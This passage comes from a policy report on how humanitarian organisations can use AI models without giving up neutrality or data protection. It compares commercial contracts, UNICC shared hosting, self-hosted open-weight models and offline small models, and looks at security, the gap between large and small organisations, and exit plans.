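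Marelli argues that the ICRC, unlike most companies, can defend itself by speaking confidentially to whoever is behind an attack and appealing to its neutral role. But it first has to know who the attacker is, and it has not publicly identified the people who stole its data in 2021.

### A commercial model under a strict contract

A negotiated contract with a vendor gives staff the strongest models, and the organisation needs no hardware of its own to run them. The contract can limit what the vendor may do with data, require notice of updates, and oblige the vendor to help with a move to another service. The organisation needs someone to negotiate these terms and check whether they change.

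Even under a strict contract, the vendor still reads each question, and its government can demand data or stop the service. Such an arrangement is therefore better suited to drafting a public leaflet than to handling a witness statement. The contract also does nothing about the vendor's military customers, unless it lets the organisation leave when the vendor takes on a new one.

### Shared hosts and the UN's AI Hub

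A shared host runs computers for several organisations, so they can split the cost of engineers. The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) has done this for UN agencies since 1971. UNICC's *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment* (2025) announced a hub that gives UN bodies and other international organisations advice, training, shared tools and custom systems. UNICC's *AI Sandbox as a Service* describes cloud-based spaces where these organisations can test models, and lists access to supercomputers as "coming soon".

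Slides from UNICC (2024) list UN privileges and immunities among the protections it offers. These could help against a government's demand for data, because UNICC could refuse in its own right instead of relying on a company to cite immunity. UNICC introduced a private cloud for international organisations in January 2025.

But Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are among the hub's technical partners, and all three have military customers. This does not prove that agencies' questions reach them. UNICC mentions "private AI models", which could mean models on its own machines or in a closed-off area of a commercial cloud. An agency should ask whose machines run the model and who can read the text.

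The sandbox is open to UN member states as well as agencies. A government at war might therefore use the same service as an agency that feeds people on both sides. UNICC could keep their data separate, but an armed group might not believe that it does.

Most charities cannot use the UN's centre and would have to pay a private host. One service on sale to British public bodies in January 2026 cost £2,500 to set up and £500 a month for the smallest installation, or £8,500 in the first year. The customer also had to supply or pay for a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most language models.

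### An open-weight model on the organisation's own servers

A server needs enough memory to hold the model's parameters. Engineers can store each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory but usually makes the answers somewhat less accurate:

Memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Model | Developer's country | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
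| Qwen3 0.6B | China | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Llama 8B | United States | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 62 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 244 GB | 61 GB |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing and for each simultaneous user. At 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model fits on a good laptop. The largest model in the table needs more memory than an ordinary desktop graphics card has.

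The UN has built a system of this kind in its own data centre. Segovia reports in *Building a Sovereign GenAI Stack for the United Nations* that the UN first ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary processors and one with 8 billion on graphics processors, which are faster but use more power. It later added models from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Staff connect through a private network, and their questions stay within it.

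Segovia gives no figures for cost or use. He works for Intel, which helped build the system and sells processors for it. The UN can change models without changing its other software, but it still depends on chip makers.

Staff can cost more than the machine. Suppose a charity buys a $30,000 server that lasts four years, spends $2,500 a year on electricity and spare parts, and pays a half-time technician $20,000 a year. The total is $30,000 a year. If a commercial subscription costs $240 per person, then:

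Break-even number of users = $30,000 ÷ $240 = 125

In an invented example, a $30,000 server would cost a charity with 40 staff $750 per person, but an agency with 500 staff only $60 per person if one server could handle the agency's workload. With only a half-time technician, the charity would also have no technical help at night and during holidays, when a displaced person may still need an answer.

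### Small models that work offline

A model that runs on a phone can keep answering questions after an army has cut the internet. *Pocket RAG* (2026) describes a first-aid system that fetches passages from medical guidance and passes them to a very small model such as Qwen3 0.6B. The paper reports cutting the wait for the first word from 14.2 seconds to 3.7, which would matter to someone trying to stop a wound from bleeding.

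The quality of the answers is a bigger problem. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2B further on 5,550 first-aid questions and answers and compressed it to 4 bits. They compared several versions on 41 questions with medically reviewed answers, using a strict scale from 0 to 5. The extra training raised the average score from about 1.26 to 2.34, and retrieval raised it to 2.51. A medical professional who rated 40 answers without knowing which version produced them gave similar scores. A model that scores about half the available points on first-aid questions is not safe to use without supervision.

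*MAM-AI* (2026) reports a better result for a narrower group, nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The app runs on ordinary Android devices, and questions never leave the device. Its developers compared two models of the same size and chose the less helpful one because it kept to its source documents about twice as faithfully, matching a leading commercial model. This is sensible in a clinic, where a midwife can look up a missing detail but may not notice an invented dose.

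Several people can also share one offline device. WeAreBrain's *Offline AI prototype for crisis response, built for Crisis Cognition* describes a small computer, the Orange Pi 5 Max, that runs a model and creates its own Wi-Fi network. Responders connect their phones and ask questions without internet access. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* outlines a similar offline system for Gaza, where more than 90,000 university students have lost access to ordinary online learning. WeAreBrain built the prototype, so its account is better evidence that the equipment works than that the answers are good.

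Offline use moves some risks to the device. A soldier who takes an unlocked phone at a checkpoint can read any conversations stored on it, though the app can delete each conversation when it closes. An army can also detect a nearby Wi-Fi signal. Staff have to bring updates by hand or wait for a connection, so an offline list of open clinics could be wrong by the afternoon.

### Which failures each option addresses

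| Failure | Commercial model, strict contract | Trusted shared host | Open-weight model on own servers | Small offline model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | Staff can test, but the vendor may change the model | Staff can test a fixed version if the host offers one | Staff can fix the version and retrain it | Same, but with weaker answers |
| Data reaching the AI provider | Less storage, no training | The developer gets nothing if the host runs the model itself | The developer gets nothing | Nothing leaves the device |
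| Compelled disclosure | Little protection | Better if the host has immunity and owns the machines | Governments must approach the organisation or seize the server | Only the device holds data |
| Loss of service | Notice and help with a move | Depends on the host and its suppliers | Continues without the developer, but needs power and repairs | Continues without the internet |
| Association with military customers | No change | Less visible, but suppliers may have them | Less, though the developer or chip maker may have them | Same as on own servers |

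Running a model on an organisation's own server keeps the organisation's questions from reaching the developer, as long as the surrounding software does not send them elsewhere. The move does not change the model's parameters, so any slant it learned in training remains. Haas points out that many models were trained on data that was not designed for humanitarian use.

Self-hosting makes bias easier to manage. A model on the organisation's own server changes only when staff change it, so the results of a bias test in Arabic and Hebrew stay valid for longer. Staff can also retrain the model on better examples, though this could add a new bias. The model's training data stops at a fixed date, so staff have to supply information about later events.

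In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. An organisation that leaves an American provider to protect its neutrality may therefore end up using a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. If the model runs on a disconnected server, its developer cannot read the organisation's questions, and China's government cannot obtain them from the developer. The model's answers may still be less even-handed about China, as the two Qwen models' answers were in the war-crimes test.

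The commander at a checkpoint will not run such a test. An armed group that sees Beijing as an enemy may object to a Chinese model even if it runs in a locked room in the organisation's office. Another group may object to Llama because American defence agencies use it. The organisation could use a weaker model from a country that neither side objects to, especially for simple translation. It can also explain where the model runs, but this will help only if the commander believes it.

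### The ICRC and the Lebanese Red Cross

The ICRC has gone further than most aid organisations in linking its technology to its principles. Its technology strategy, summarised on its website, covers open-source software, data storage and AI, and requires technology choices to respect neutrality, independence and impartiality. The ICRC opened a cyberspace delegation in Luxembourg in November 2022 and describes it in *Luxembourg* as a safe place to test digital services.

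The ICRC's *Role of Open Source in Humanitarian Action* (2025) reports that the delegation's research unit is developing an open-source data centre, satellite connections and secure mobile phones. The document, a notice for a conference talk, presents initial lessons and includes a request for advice from other open-source developers on unresolved dilemmas, so the work was still at an early stage in October 2025.

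RedSafe, one of the services involved, is a platform where people affected by war can register and use digital services. An ICRC job notice, *Digital Humanitarian Platform R&D Infrastructure Architect*, describes plans for a new version based on open-source software and designed to be as neutral and independent as possible. The ICRC has also studied the tools of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which uses open-source software to manage its data centre and has its own system for storing and sharing files.

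The location in Luxembourg adds legal protection. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) discusses the agreement that gives the ICRC privileges and immunities there. If the ICRC also owns the machines, a government can demand ICRC data from fewer companies.

The ICRC has looked beyond Europe for alternatives to American suppliers. Its Beijing delegation is one of its largest purchasing offices, according to CISS and ICRC's *Symposium on the Responsible Use of Technology in Humanitarian Action*, a report on the ICRC's December 2025 meeting with a Chinese university think tank. Contact with Chinese developers gives the ICRC more choice, but it might also worry governments that distrust Chinese equipment.

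The Lebanese Red Cross, with a much smaller budget, has developed local AI systems. *When AI Fails Us* presents them as an alternative to opaque commercial models and says they are designed so that staff can explain the results, control the data and adapt the tools to their work. The paper argues for them more on grounds of accountability than performance. They are a useful example of what a national society can build, but they are not evidence that a local model answers as well as a commercial one.

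The Lebanese Red Cross uses local AI but still relies on commercial software. In May 2026 its *Invitation to bid ITB 2026 037 HF* (2026) sought a company to develop its Salesforce platform, which comes from an American vendor. Organisations will often have to accept this mixture. The gain in trust may not justify the cost of replacing a working customer database, particularly if it holds little sensitive data.

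### KoboToolbox as shared infrastructure

Aid organisations can also share software that none of them could afford to build alone. KoboToolbox lets field workers fill in survey forms offline on a phone and send them later. Tens of thousands of organisations use it. A non-profit based in the United States maintains its open-source code.

Its co-founders, Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, think AI for aid work could follow the same approach. They argue that the sector needs good-enough models that work in many languages and that outsiders can inspect, rather than the most powerful ones. They also want the option of running such tools locally or offline.

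KoboToolbox can already use AI to transcribe and translate recorded interviews and help analyse the answers. Its developers are also working on an AI interviewer that detects incomplete replies and asks follow-up questions. Automatic transcription could save a small charity days of typing, but a translation could change what a displaced woman appears to have said if it uses a word that one side in the war prefers.

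Vinck and Pham warn that free, open-source software is trustworthy only if somebody maintains it, trains its users and decides who may change it. They call a resource with such shared rules a digital commons. The rules also matter for neutrality, because without them a large donor could gain influence over a tool that thousands of organisations use. KoboToolbox is shared through a non-profit, but American law still applies to it because it is based in the United States.

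### Security, performance and the gap between organisations

A small organisation may protect a server worse than a large cloud company would. Even the ICRC, which has its own security specialists, had failed to install an important security patch before its breach. A charity with one part-time technician could easily make the same mistake, and attackers who got in might steal every conversation it had moved there for safety.

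Open-source software also has suppliers. Programs often download components automatically from public collections. Marelli describes how the security researcher Alex Birsan uploaded components to such collections under the same names as companies' private ones. Some systems downloaded the public version instead, which let Birsan's code run inside Apple and Microsoft. An attacker could use the same trick against the programs that run an aid organisation's model.

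The model file is another weak point. CISS and ICRC report that Andrea Cavallaro, a professor at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said at the Beijing meeting that changing just four of a model's 7 billion parameters could make it collapse. Staff can detect even a tiny change to a downloaded file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the developer published, but this would not reveal a weakness that the developer had put there.

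Lower performance can also harm people. If a self-hosted model mistranslates a medical complaint that a commercial model would have translated correctly, the patient suffers for the organisation's independence. The performance gap will be smaller for searching approved documents than for translating a rare dialect. An organisation should measure the gap for each task, using its own questions, before it gives up the better model.

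Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, argues in Digital Watch's *Building trustworthy AI for humanitarian response* that most humanitarian tasks do not need huge computers and that open-source models make independent systems affordable. This is plausible for hardware, since small models need little memory, but less convincing for staff. Coppi found that aid organisations' discussions tend to stall once a project needs several years of planning or a lot of money upfront.

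Local groups are in the hardest position. They receive only 3% to 5% of humanitarian funding, according to Lacombe Lavigne's *Can artificial intelligence provide leverage for local organisations?* Volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, who have helped more than 11.5 million people since the war began, use AI to meet donors' paperwork requirements. Lacombe Lavigne fears that richer organisations will get better protection and more suitable tools, while other groups rely on ordinary commercial ones. A volunteer in Khartoum who had to give up a free chatbot for the sake of digital sovereignty might have less time to bring people food.

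Large agencies could let local partners use their servers. This would spread the cost, but the partners would then depend on an agency that might also be their donor and that could read their files unless the system kept each organisation's files separate. Servers run jointly by several organisations would avoid some of these problems if local groups had a say in the rules.

### An exit plan

An organisation needs an exit plan even if it stays with its present vendor. CERN gave this some thought in its MALT project, which looked for open software with "simple exit strategies and low switching costs". Here is what a plan might contain for a chatbot that tells 20,000 displaced people where to find clinics and food:

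| Part of the plan | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Copies | Save the articles, instructions and test questions every week, in formats that other programs can open |
| Second model | Keep an open-weight model ready on a rented or shared server |
| Decision | Name a manager and a deputy who may order the move without waiting for headquarters |
| Triggers | Consider moving if the vendor's government joins the war, the terms become unacceptable or the service fails for four hours |
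| Fallback | Keep a staffed phone line and a printed list of clinics on both sides of the front line |
| Deletion | Require the old vendor to erase the conversations and confirm it in writing |

The organisation should store the copies outside the vendor's account and have a way to contact staff that does not depend on the vendor.

A common connection format makes it easier to switch to the second model. The UN's system accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses, so its teams can keep much of their existing software. With a shared format, a technician could connect the chatbot to the new server in minutes. Staff would still have to check that the new model follows the old instructions and uses the same names for disputed towns.

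Aid organizations should do most of the work of checking a second model before they need to switch to it. If they ask it 200 questions in five languages, ten times each, software can check all 10,000 answers for obvious errors. Reading one in ten, at a minute each, would take staff about 17 hours, which a small team could manage every three months. In the same week, they could switch the chatbot to the second model for an hour, with staff reading each answer before it goes out.

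A second supplier costs money, and its software needs security updates too. In their draft, the ICRC and IFRC also ask the Red Cross movement to simplify its systems, which can conflict with their advice to use more suppliers. An organisation could limit the conflict by keeping a second model only for services that people would miss within a day, which would include the chatbot but not a tool that shortens annual reports.

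The plan should also cover the organisation's own departure from the country. Participants in the Beijing meeting described biometric databases that had no proper way to erase records when aid organisations withdrew, which could leave very sensitive data exposed. Staff who host their own AI therefore need to know who may order the server wiped and how to wipe it, even if they have only ten minutes to leave the building.
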